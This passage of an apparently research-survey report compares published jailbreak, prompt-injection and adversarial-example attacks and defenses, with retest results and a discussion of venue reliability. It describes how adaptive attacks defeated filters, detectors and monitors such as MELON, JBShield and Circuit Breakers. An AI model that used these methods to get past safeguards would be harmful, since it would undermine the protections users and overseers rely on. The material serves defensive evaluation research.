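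Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, used multi-turn conversations in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu (Zulu). Their automated attack succeeded on commercial models 59.8% of the time on average. Human testers did better in all four languages, by one point in Kiswahili and by 20 in Afrikaans. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that poor translation limited the automated attack. If so, better translation could make the weakness easier to exploit, at least until safety training improves.

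### Images that worked only on their own targets

The GCG preprint reported that strings found on open models also worked on commercial ones. Researchers had seen similar transfer between image classifiers, so an image optimized to jailbreak one vision-language model seemed likely to work on others. A 2024 preprint by Niu and colleagues claimed to have found such images. Qi and colleagues had reported weaker transfer at AAAI 2024, a general AI conference outside the four families. Their images made other models' responses more toxic but did not fully jailbreak them.

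*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger test, with more than 40 open models. The researchers used gradients to optimize an image against one model and then tried it on the rest. Claude 3 Opus judged whether the responses were both harmful and helpful to an attacker, and the team compared the results with those for the image before optimization. The optimized image always jailbroke the model it was optimized against but had little or no effect on any other, even one with the same language model or image-processing component. Images optimized against groups of eight models worked on all eight but on no model outside the group.

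Attacks partly transferred between near-copies. When four models had the same starting point and overlapping training data, an image optimized on one raised the score on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on its own target. An image lost most of its effect on the same model after further training. Optimizing against eight models very similar to the target worked nearly perfectly, but an attacker would rarely have eight near-copies of a commercial model.

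Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that images give the attacker too much freedom. GCG chooses about 20 tokens from a vocabulary of at most 160,000, while their images had 512 by 512 pixels with three color values each. The numbers of possible inputs are roughly

$$160{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{104} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 256^{512\times 512\times 3} \approx 10^{1{,}900{,}000}.$$

The search has so many images to choose from that it can easily find one that exploits quirks of the models it attacks. This would also explain why attacking eight models took no longer than attacking one. The team did not test this conjecture directly.

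### Why the image results conflicted

Schaeffer and colleagues were not certain why Niu and colleagues found transfer, but they identified several differences in measurement. Niu and colleagues counted a response as a success if it did not begin with a refusal phrase, so nonsense could count. They also accepted responses that mostly repeated the request. Most importantly, they did not report how often the models answered without the optimized image.

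Schaeffer and colleagues checked one of the preprint's main examples by sending the same text to the same model without an image. The response was almost identical, so the image had probably contributed nothing. The reported success rate on that model, about 25%, was also close to what they found on their own models with no attack. As with the Scots Gaelic example, checking a single showcased response revealed a problem that wasn't visible in the overall rate.

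Schaeffer and colleagues said that transferable images might exist and that a better search might find them. In February 2026, *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* reported such images and attributed the earlier failures to overfitting to the model under attack. The two results are compatible because the newer attack searches differently, but defenders can no longer rely on image attacks working only on their original targets. The 2024 result from Schaeffer and colleagues also did not cover images that people design by hand.

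### Seventeen attacks under one setup

*JailbreakRadar*, which appeared at ACL 2025, is useful because it compares 17 attacks using the same requests and judge, rather than checking one claim closely. Chu and colleagues also sent the requests without any attack, which gives a baseline that many attack papers lack. The table shows the success rates for seven attacks on five of the nine models. GCG and AutoDAN, which searches for prompts with a genetic algorithm, need a model's weights, so Chu and colleagues ran them only on open models. DeepSeek-V3 was the newest model in the test.

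| Attack | Original venue | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Simple Adaptive Attacks* | ICLR | 100% | 88% | 55% | 74% | 100% |
| AutoDAN | ICLR | 98% | 58% | 50% | – | – |
| *Tree of Attacks* | NeurIPS | 74% | 44% | 43% | 71% | 76% |
| *Twenty Queries* | SaTML | 76% | 48% | 41% | 80% | 92% |
| translation into Zulu | NeurIPS workshop | 18% | 8% | 21% | 76% | 49% |
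| GCG | none (preprint) | 87% | 56% | 48% | – | – |
| popular hand-written prompt | none (website) | 99% | 13% | 0% | 62% | 100% |
| no attack | – | 52% | 31% | 39% | 38% | 49% |

With no attack (the last row), Llama 3.1 answered 39% of the requests, partly because Chu and colleagues included requests that a model has little reason to refuse. The *Twenty Queries* attack raised this to only 41%. The average across all 17 attacks was 26%, lower than with no attack. Chu and colleagues think the model had learned to recognise the jailbreaks and refused because of them.

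The baseline also depends on the type of request. For illegal activities, the baseline across the nine models was 3%, and the attacks raised the rate to 42% on average. For requests that break rules on disclosing the use of AI, the baseline was 94%, and the attacks lowered the rate to 67%. An attack whose overall rate is barely above the baseline can therefore still be very useful for requests that models normally refuse.

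Chu and colleagues found that translating requests into Zulu succeeded 76% of the time on GPT-4, twice the baseline. This supports the original claim that translation reduces refusals on that model, though they used another language model as the judge and did not try to replicate the original 53% exactly. On Vicuna and Llama 2, Zulu did worse than English, probably because these models read Zulu poorly. The original paper's title named only GPT-4, and the attack did not work on language models in general.

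*Simple Adaptive Attacks* had the highest average, 87% over the nine models, so its claim to work on many leading models holds up well in this comparison. But the attack starts from a hand-written prompt template, and its average fell to zero when Chu and colleagues added PromptGuard, a small model that screens prompts. *Twenty Queries* and *Tree of Attacks*, which write a new prompt for each request, still averaged 56% and 59% with PromptGuard in place. An attack's rank on models without filters may therefore be a poor guide to its rank on a commercial service that has them.

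### Wrong claims and outdated ones

The best way to tell a wrong claim from an outdated one is to run the attack on its original model with a reliable judge. If the attack fails there, the claim was probably wrong. If it succeeds there but fails on a newer model, the claim may have been right when the paper came out.

The Scots Gaelic example does not hold up, because StrongREJECT tested it on the same version of GPT-4 and got no useful answer. The image showcased in the preprint by Niu and colleagues does not hold up either, because the target model gave nearly the same response without it.

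*Tree of Attacks* had a published success rate of 94% on GPT-4o, and Fang and colleagues got 86% when they repeated the test. They then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, with AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge, and *Tree of Attacks* never succeeded on GPT-5.1. DeepInception, which wraps a request in nested fiction, also never succeeded on GPT-5.1, although their repeat of its GPT-4 test got 42.0%, close to the published 41.6%. The results on GPT-5.1 don't show that the published rates were wrong, because those rates were for different models.

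The averages over all 30 attacks differ just as widely:

| Target model | Mean ASR over 30 attacks |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% |

Age explains only part of this spread. Qwen3-14B came out about a year after GPT-4o and was nearly as vulnerable. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, is a few months older than GPT-5.1 but resisted far more attacks. In the tests by Chu and colleagues, attacks had the highest average success rate against DeepSeek-V3, the newest of the nine models. Some attacks may work better on newer models, because a more capable model can follow an encoded or translated request that an older one could not.

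An attack's success on one model is a poor guide to its success on another, even when the models were released around the same time. One attack that mixes a harmful request with a harmless task succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-5.1, 100% to Qwen3-14B and none to GPT-OSS-120B. A paper that tested only one of these models could have reported that the attack almost always works or that it never does, and other researchers could have reproduced either result on the same model.

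Low average success rates can also hide serious weaknesses. Half of the 30 attacks never succeeded on GPT-OSS-120B, but one that makes the model reconstruct a disguised request step by step succeeded 82% of the time. A test with only a few well-known attacks could easily have missed this weakness.

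## Which defense claims hold up

Published defenses usually do much worse than originally reported when researchers design attacks specifically for them. Most of the evidence comes from defenses for image classifiers, which researchers were retesting years before chatbots became common.

Papers on image classifiers report robust accuracy, the share of images still labeled correctly when an attacker can change each pixel within a set limit. Higher robust accuracy is better for the defender, unlike a higher attack success rate (ASR). Three image datasets are common: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in many classes).

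### Nine papers from ICLR 2018

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) retested nine defenses from papers accepted at ICLR that year, all of which claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the classifier. It left out two defenses with mathematical proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. The attacks defeated six of the nine defenses completely and one partially under each paper's own threat model, while the other two held.

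The seven defenses that failed all disrupted gradient descent, the standard step-by-step attack, but did not eliminate the pictures that fool the classifier. Some rounded the pixel values, which leaves no gradient to follow. Others changed the picture at random, so each gradient described only one random version. Others ran such a long chain of computations that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became enormous. Athalye and colleagues call all of these obfuscated gradients, and got around them by using a smooth approximation of the rounding step, averaging over many random versions, or rewriting the problem to avoid the long chain.

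The table shows the cases for which they quote a claim that can be compared with their own result.

| Defense | Claimed robust accuracy | After retesting |
|---|---|---|
| thermometer encoding (rounds pixel values into steps) | 50% | 0% |
| thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| input transformations (rebuild the picture) | over 60% | 0% |
| random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
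| PixelDefend (moves the picture toward likelier ones) | 46% | 9% |
| cascade adversarial training | 16% | 15% |

"Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which proposed the resizing defense, considered an attack on many random versions at once but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Averaging the gradients over random versions was enough to defeat the defense. "Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense" tested another random defense with an attack that took only one step. Under a stronger attack, that defense's robust accuracy fell to 0%.

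The two defenses that held up both used adversarial training, in which developers train the classifier on pictures altered to fool it. The better-known version, by Madry and colleagues, generates new altered pictures throughout training and kept a robust accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10. Adding thermometer encoding lowered that to 30%. "Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding" tested its own defense with a strong attack and claimed little, which is largely why its claim held.

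Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs that a defense may be hiding its gradients:

- a one-step attack does better than one with many steps;
- a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack;
- an attack with no limit on the changes still fails on some pictures;
- random guessing finds adversarial pictures that the gradient attack misses;
- a looser limit on the changes doesn't help the attacker.

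Researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs of gradient obfuscation as proof of robustness. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs do not cover every case. Any of them is a reason to suspect a defense, but a defense may still be weak without them.

### Thirteen defenses with better tests

Two years later, nearly all defense papers included some kind of adaptive attack, but Tramèr and colleagues still got past all 13 defenses they tested. They had picked the defenses from machine learning conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and they published every result. The table shows the results for six of them on CIFAR-10, at the perturbation limit used in each test.

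| Defense | Original robust accuracy | After retesting |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% |
| mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | about 50% | 32% |
| asymmetrical adversarial training, first version | 30% | 11% |
| asymmetrical adversarial training, second version | 55% | 37% |

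The errors were more varied than in 2018. The paper on ensemble diversity, which trains several models to disagree in useful ways, stopped its main attacks after ten steps. Larger steps alone cut the accuracy from 48% to 26%, and 250 steps cut it to 10%. In the implementation of the error-correcting codes defense, an unnecessary pair of mathematical operations made the gradients unstable. The paper on mixup inference, which blends each picture with others, averaged the results of several failed attacks. Averaging the gradients at every step worked much better and brought the accuracy close to the 42.5% that the same model reached without the defense.

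One defense was designed to detect adversarial images rather than label them correctly. The paper introducing it reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues then created adversarial images that matched ordinary ones on the statistics the detector used, and it detected none of them.

Asymmetrical adversarial training is the most instructive case for reviewers, because Tramèr and colleagues thought its authors seemed to have done everything right and expected their own attacks on it to fail. Its only visible fault was that the authors' attack tried to fool all of the defense's detectors when it needed to fool just one, which wasted some of the permitted change to the image. A reviewer would have had to work through the attack's formula to notice.

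Tramèr and colleagues sent their findings to the researchers behind all 13 defenses. Twelve of the groups acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not respond. Tramèr's team notes that many of these methods may still have some merit. For example, ME-Net's underlying classifier turned out to be slightly robust without any of the defense's other parts.

### AI-Guardian and Sabre

Two image-classifier defenses accepted by the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, AI-Guardian in 2023 and Sabre in 2024, failed even more clearly.

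AI-Guardian relies on a secret. It covers part of each picture with a hidden pattern, has the classifier give scrambled labels for the covered pictures, and then unscrambles the labels. Its developers assumed that an attacker would have to break into the server to learn the pattern. In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) worked it out from the unprotected classifier and the defended one's answers to ordinary queries, recovering each part of the secret in all 100 trials. AI-Guardian's robustness on MNIST fell from a claimed 98% to 8%, and its developers acknowledged the break. GPT-4 wrote all the attack code from Carlini's instructions.

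Sabre filters suspected noise out of a picture before classifying it. The Sabre paper reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the best earlier defense. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) found that Sabre's test code replaced the filter's gradient with a rough estimate. Researchers use such estimates for steps that have no usable gradient, but Sabre's filter had one. When Carlini changed the one line responsible, accuracy under attack fell to 0%.

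The Sabre team accepted this result and released new code with a rounding step that the paper had not described, saying it had always been part of the defense. Carlini found that the gradient of this step pointed away from the adversarial pictures. After he fixed this, his attack always succeeded on CIFAR-10, though he had to train his own model because the team had not supplied one. On MNIST it succeeded only 21% of the time, but simple rounding, a method from 2017, had already limited attacks to a 13% success rate. The team then released a third version, whose accuracy fell to 0% under attack on their own CIFAR-10 model, and a fourth without rounding, whose accuracy fell to 4%. They said the fourth version matched the original experiments, which contradicts their claim that rounding had always been part of the defense. Carlini sent them altered pictures that defeated the fourth version,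 but they did not agree to check them.

The authors also replied to an early draft of his criticisms. They had taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each picture, and had left attacks designed against Sabre for future work. In effect, they conceded the main point, that they had not tried to break their own defense. They also defended some odd results. On a set of speech recordings, Sabre was 83.57% accurate without an attack and up to 95.68% accurate under attack. They explained that ordinary recordings also contain noise, and that Sabre filters more strongly when it detects more noise.

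Reviewers could have spotted problems in both papers without running any code. Sabre reported about 93% accuracy even when an attacker could change every picture enough to turn it solid gray. AI-Guardian reported that attacks succeeded less than 15% of the time even when the attacker could replace the central 90% of the picture. An attack that fails with that much freedom is almost certainly faulty. Carlini suspects that reviewers are more drawn to near-perfect robustness than to a small improvement. If he is right, conferences may favor defenses whose robustness has been overestimated.

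### Twelve defenses for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr and colleagues, is the largest retest of language model defenses. It retests 12 recent defenses, chosen to cover a wide range of techniques. Most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero.

Only two of the 12, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are mainly defenses against jailbreaks. The team tested the others against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in what the model reads. The attack methods are similar, but success is defined differently. For eight of the prompt injection defenses, the team used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model handles email, calendars and other tools for a user. An attack succeeds if the model carries out the attacker's task, for example by sending a particular email. Software can check this more reliably than whether an answer is harmful.

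The team used four kinds of attack and chose those it thought most likely to work on each defense:

- **Reinforcement learning:** a language model proposes an attack, sees the response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds in each of 32 sessions per item. The team gave this model the methods section of the defense's paper and trained it further on its results.
- **Search:** a language model improves on earlier attempts, using up to 800 queries for each scenario. A second model rates the attempts from 1 to 10.
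- **Gradients:** the team used GCG, but only against RPO.
- **People:** over 500 contestants competed for $20,000 in prizes.

For the two jailbreak defenses, the team used requests from HarmBench and used HarmBench's classifier to help guide the attacks. They checked successful attacks by hand because an automated attack may exploit the scoring instead of defeating the defense. Against one defense, StruQ, the automated attack raised its score just by repeating a string many times.

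In the table, the column for AgentDojo's fixed attack gives the success rate of an old attack that nobody adapted to the defense. The AgentDojo figures are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model. Without any defense, the fixed attack succeeded on Gemini 30% of the time and the search attack 100% of the time. A dash means the team tested the defense on other benchmarks. The venues come from the team's reference list, and conferences may have accepted some of the papers it lists as preprints.

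| Defense | Method | Venue cited | AgentDojo's fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks trusted text | preprint | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request | none (website) | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | adds an optimized instruction | preprint | – | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | further training | NeurIPS 2024 | – | 100% |
| StruQ | further training | preprint | – | 100% |
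| MetaSecAlign | further training | preprint | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | filter | none (company) | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | filter | preprint | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | filter | ACL 2025 | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | filter | none (company) | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | hidden test question | IEEE S&P 2025 | – | every case |
| MELON | second run with a different task | ICML 2025 | 0% | 89% |

The evaluation errors resemble those in image research. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign trained models on examples of attacks, but the models did not learn to resist new ones. MetaSecAlign reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, where the search attack reached 96%. Filters had trouble with requests that looked like routine office procedure.

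Like AI-Guardian, Data Sentinel and MELON depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the model uses the same tools again. On the open model Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defense and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

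Independent work supports the finding that Circuit Breakers can be broken. Schwinn and Geisler had already broken both models that the Circuit Breakers developers released, with a 100% success rate, according to *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026). They made only three changes to an attack from the developers' own evaluation. That attack alters the numbers into which the model converts words, so it isn't a jailbreak in the strict sense, but Nasr and colleagues got the same rate with ordinary text.

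### Defenses that still helped

A defense that fails against a persistent attacker can still make attacks harder. The next table shows the search attack's success rates on four models, without a defense and with two of the defenses.

| Model | No defense | Spotlighting | PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 99% | 71% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 47% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99% | 61% |
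| MetaSecAlign 70B | 96% | 99% | 64% |

PIGuard lowered the rate on every model by at least 26 percentage points. But it reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%, so most companies would not want to use it in this form.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defenses, such as Spotlighting, make a model no more robust. Their figures support this for three of the four models. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate from 75% to 47% without reducing the number of tasks completed. That difference is larger than sampling error alone would usually produce with 80 scenarios. But the search attack's results vary a lot between runs, and the team ran it only once per scenario, so the test needs repeating. The team expects that more attempts would also defeat GPT-5 Mini.

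In one of the contest's challenges, 11.1% of the submissions against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. This suggests that MELON stopped most attempts, although the comparison is not controlled because contestants chose what to submit and how often. As a group, the contestants still beat every challenge. Individuals were less successful. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios that the contest shared with the search attack, and only one of them did better than the search attack, with 75% compared to 69%.

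### Retests from 2026

JBShield is a jailbreak defense that monitors a model's internal activity for two signals, one for harmful content and one for jailbreaking. It blocks a prompt only if both signals are strong. The JBShield paper reported a 0% success rate on Llama-3-8B for a version of GCG meant to get around the defense. This was the right kind of test, but the attack was too weak. Derya and Sunar designed an attack that suppresses the signal for harmful content and leaves the other alone. It succeeded 46.2% of the time on average over five settings, and 53.4% in the best one. Against a version of JBShield that also tries to correct the model's behavior, it succeeded 30.7% of the time.

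Derya and Sunar propose a replacement that compares signals from several layers of the model. Their best attack on it, with full knowledge of the defense, succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computing. The result is promising, but they were testing their own defense, as was the JBShield team when it reported 0%.

A defense may also work on one model and not on another. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* tested paraphrasing, which rewords the user's prompt before the model sees it. Paraphrasing lowered the ASR from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B, but on Mistral-7B the ASR was 50% without it and 60% with it. Reminding the model to behave responsibly was the most effective of the four defenses tested, but the test covered only two models. All these figures are provisional and come from a rule-based judge.

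The best recent result for a defense comes from research on prompt injection rather than jailbreaking. Some developers leave the language model unchanged and use a separate program to decide which actions an agent may take. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a success rate of 4.2% for ordinary attacks on such a defense and 2.6% for adaptive ones. These results are preliminary, with a sample size of only three. Earlier, other researchers retested three defenses for agents, Progent, CaMeL and DRIFT, on more realistic tasks and found that the defenses blocked too many legitimate actions and that the right policies were difficult to set.

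No type of jailbreak defense seems to be fully robust to adaptive attacks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, found that some vulnerability to these attacks remained across the approaches it compared. It concluded that current methods can provide limited, but not complete, robustness against strong attackers.

### What formal guarantees cover

A mathematical proof can rule out attacks that nobody has thought of, which no experiment can do. But it applies only to the changes and conditions it describes.

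For image classifiers, the best-known method is randomized smoothing. The defender adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common label. Let $\sigma$ be the strength of the noise, $p_A$ the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ that of the next most common. No change to the picture with a total size below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

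can alter the result. Here, $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the total size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In practice, the defender estimates the probabilities from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

With strong noise ($\sigma = 0.5$, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1), $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the radius is about 1.16. Changing all 150,528 color values of a 224-by-224 picture by the usual limit of 8/255 gives a total size of

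$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 12.2,$$

more than ten times the guaranteed radius. If the attacker changes every value equally, the guarantee covers changes of less than 1/255. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) makes the same point, that the guaranteed radius is usually smaller than changes people can't see. It adds that smoothing takes a lot of computing. The guarantee also covers only whether the label stays the same, not whether it was right to begin with.

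Adversarial training has no such proof, but it has held up in many retests. According to the same paper, though, it becomes impractical for large models, lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, and protects only against the kind of change used in training.

For language models, Erase-and-Check offers a guarantee against added text. In its simplest form, it removes tokens from the end of a prompt one at a time and has a safety filter check the full prompt and each shortened version. If the filter flags any version, the defense blocks the prompt. Suppose the filter recognizes a harmful request $P$ and the attacker appends a string $s$ of at most 20 tokens. If the defense removes up to 20 tokens, one of the 21 versions it checks is $P$ itself, so it will block the prompt whatever $s$ contains.

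The proof for Erase-and-Check covers short added strings of the kind GCG produces. It doesn't apply if the string is longer than the limit, if the filter misses the plain request, or if the attacker rewrites the request instead of adding to it. Derya and Sunar note that attackers can get around the defense with fluent jailbreaks. The successful attacks on Erase-and-Check in JailbreakBench therefore don't contradict the proof.

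Defenses such as CaMeL protect agents by having them plan their actions from the user's request before they read any outside material, so instructions hidden in that material cannot change the plan. Nasr and colleagues did not test these defenses because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios they had chosen. However, planning ahead is possible only for some tasks, since an agent often has to read a message before it knows what to do. It also does not protect against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker.

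A defense can still fail when its paper's title includes the word "provable". MELON's title does, but the defense depended on attackers not exploiting the difference between its two runs, and the search attack learned to exploit it.

### Which defenses researchers choose to retest

The next table counts the retested defenses by venue family. It combines the retests by Carlini, Athalye et al., Tramèr et al., and Nasr et al. It leaves out JBShield and the eight defenses for which Nasr et al. cite no conference.

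| Venue family | Defenses retested | Weaker than claimed | Claim held |
|---|---|---|---|
| machine learning | 24 | 22 | 2 |
| security | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| NLP | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| vision | 0 | – | – |

These counts are not failure rates, because researchers tend to retest prominent defenses they expect to break. Carlini picked AI-Guardian partly because it was "obviously insecure". Athalye and colleagues left out defenses with proofs, and Nasr and colleagues left out those that plan ahead, which are among the most likely to hold. A researcher who tries to break a defense and fails also has less to publish. Carlini is an author of every retest in the table, so the table partly reflects his interests.

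The ICLR 2018 study comes closest to a real failure rate because it covered nearly all the relevant papers from one conference. Seven of the nine papers it tested failed. The failure rate would be 7 of 12 (58%) if the three papers it left out had all held up, and 10 of 12 (83%) if they had all failed. These figures cover only image defenses at that conference, and one of the seven failed methods was intended to detect altered pictures rather than to serve as a defense.

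Surprisingly, the table includes no vision conferences, even though most of the retested defenses protect image classifiers. Those defenses appeared at machine learning and security conferences. All three security papers come from the IEEE symposium, and the only NLP paper is PIGuard. Circuit Breakers is the only one of the 28 designed mainly to stop jailbreaks, so the table provides almost no evidence on whether jailbreak defenses from one family outlast those from another.

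## Whether the venue predicts what holds up

The venue is a useful predictor if, over many jailbreak papers, knowing it helps someone forecast more accurately whether a paper's main claim will survive a retest, even when they already know the paper's type, date and methods. If it doesn't help, a reader who already knows those things can ignore the venue.

No published study seems to have compared venues by how well the results in their jailbreak papers hold up, or in their adversarial robustness papers more generally. The available evidence comes from small counts of retested papers, a few studies of whether other machine learning results are reproducible, and research on journals in psychology and the social sciences.

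### How little the existing counts can show

Nasr and colleagues got past all 12 language model defenses they tested. With no survivors in the sample, no feature of the papers can distinguish survivors from failures. The result also doesn't prove that every defense of this kind would fail. If a share $s$ of all defenses would survive, the chance that 12 randomly chosen ones all fail is $(1-s)^{12}$. This chance falls to 5% when

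$$s = 1 - 0.05^{1/12} \approx 0.22.$$

If twelve randomly sampled defenses all failed, the true survival rate could still be as high as about 22% (a one-sided 95% bound). Nasr and colleagues did not sample at random, so this bound may not apply to language model defenses in general.

The counts for individual venue families are even weaker evidence. All three retested defenses from security conferences failed, but if those three were a random sample, the survival rate among all such defenses could still be as high as 63%. The counts for NLP and vision defenses, and for the attacks that Fang and colleagues repeated, are also too small to compare families.

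A proper comparison would need many more papers. Suppose 90% of defenses fail in one family and 70% in another. With failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their average $\bar p$, the number needed per family for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 62.$$

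That makes 248 defenses across four families, or 62 per family. Comparing every pair of families takes six tests, and the standard correction for multiple tests raises the number needed to about 96 per family. Telling 90% from 80% would take about 199 per family even without the correction. The four retests covered 28 defenses altogether.

Even a large difference between families would help little in predicting whether a single paper holds up. Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), where lower is better. If 90% of the papers in one family fail and 70% fail in another of the same size, a forecaster who gives every paper an 80% chance of failing will score 0.16 on average, and one who uses each family's own rate will score 0.15.

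### Reproducing machine learning papers

Raff came closest to a direct test, because he recorded where each of the 255 machine learning papers he tried to reproduce had appeared. He counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims, and he succeeded with 162 papers (63.5%, slightly more than the 62% that Olszewski and colleagues quote). He then tested, one at a time, whether 26 features of the papers were related to success.

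Neither the specific venue ($p = 0.342$) nor its type, such as conference or journal ($p = 0.631$), had a statistically significant relationship with whether Raff could reproduce a paper. Raff reproduced 90 of 148 conference papers (61%) and 57 of 88 journal papers (65%). The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 9 points in favor of conferences to 17 points in favor of journals, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Comparisons between individual conferences are even less certain because each had fewer papers.

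Raff chose papers that interested him and did all the work himself, and he warns that this selection may have affected the venue result. He tested venue alone and did not check whether it improved a forecast based on the other features. All his papers predate research on jailbreaking chatbots. Most importantly, a defense that someone can rebuild from its description may still fail against an adaptive attack. His result gives reason to doubt that venue strongly predicts whether a reported number can be reproduced, but it provides no evidence about the other ways a claim can hold up.

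Among papers with code from the four main security conferences, Olszewski and colleagues reproduced the results of 21 of 92 from USENIX Security (23%), 19 of 96 from CCS (20%), 11 of 61 from the IEEE symposium (18%) and 8 of 49 from NDSS (16%). Differences of this size could easily arise by chance ($p \approx 0.80$ in a chi-squared test). The counts cover only security conferences, so they can't show how security compares with vision, NLP or machine learning.

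### Prestige and reliability in other fields

Readers may trust a famous venue because it rejects most submissions. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* (Dougherty and Horne, 2022) tested a similar assumption in psychology and related fields. It measured prestige by impact factor, which is based on how often other researchers cite a journal's articles. Its data included 190 attempts to replicate published findings from 27 journals, and 80 of those attempts succeeded.

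Findings from journals with higher impact factors were somewhat less likely to replicate, but this was close to no evidence either way. The Bayes factor was 1.5, meaning the data were 1.5 times as likely if the relationship exists as if it doesn't. A simpler model based on impact factor explained about 2% of the variation in outcomes.

Dougherty and Horne also analyzed 45,144 articles for errors in reported statistics. Errors that changed whether a result counted as significant fell from about 4 per 100 tests in the journals with the lowest impact factors to just under 2 in those with the highest. But the statistical evidence for the findings was slightly weaker in the higher-impact journals. Both effects are too small to help much in judging a single article.

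This is good evidence against relying on prestige within a discipline. It is less relevant to comparing security and vision conferences, because the four families of conferences are all selective and differ mainly in subject and review rules. Replicating a psychology finding also means collecting new data from people, whereas a jailbreak researcher can often query the same model again.

A recent project, SCORE, is closer to the question because it compared whole fields. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), SCORE sampled claims from 3,900 papers in 62 social and behavioral science journals. No field did consistently better than the others when researchers reran the original analysis, tried other reasonable analyses and collected new data. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*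 reports that the replication rate with new data varied by discipline from 42.5% to 63.1%, though some of these rates were very uncertain.

Results in economics and political science were reproduced more often than those in other fields when the original analysis was rerun, and researchers in those two fields had also shared their data more often. This suggests that a difference between fields can come from a practice, such as data sharing, that readers can check in each paper.

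### Other reasons the families might differ

Even a large random sample could mislead if the families publish different mixes of attack and defense papers. Suppose the claims hold up in 80% of attack papers and 20% of defense papers, whatever the venue. They would then hold up in 68% of papers from a family with 80 attack papers and 20 defense papers, but in only 32% from a family with the opposite mix. The 36-point gap would come entirely from the mix of papers, not from how well either family reviews them.

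In Raff's data, reproducibility varied widely by type of paper. He reproduced 66 of 80 mainly empirical papers but only 31 of 84 mainly theoretical ones. He also reproduced 27 of 28 papers on deep learning and none of the six on Bayesian methods, though he warns that his own expertise may have affected the results by topic.

Many authors publish in several families. Chao, for example, co-wrote both *Twenty Queries* (SaTML) and JailbreakBench (NeurIPS). If one careful group publishes most of a small family's papers, the family may look reliable because of that group. Raff noticed that he could regularly reproduce some authors' work and regularly failed with others', but he did not include authorship in his analysis.

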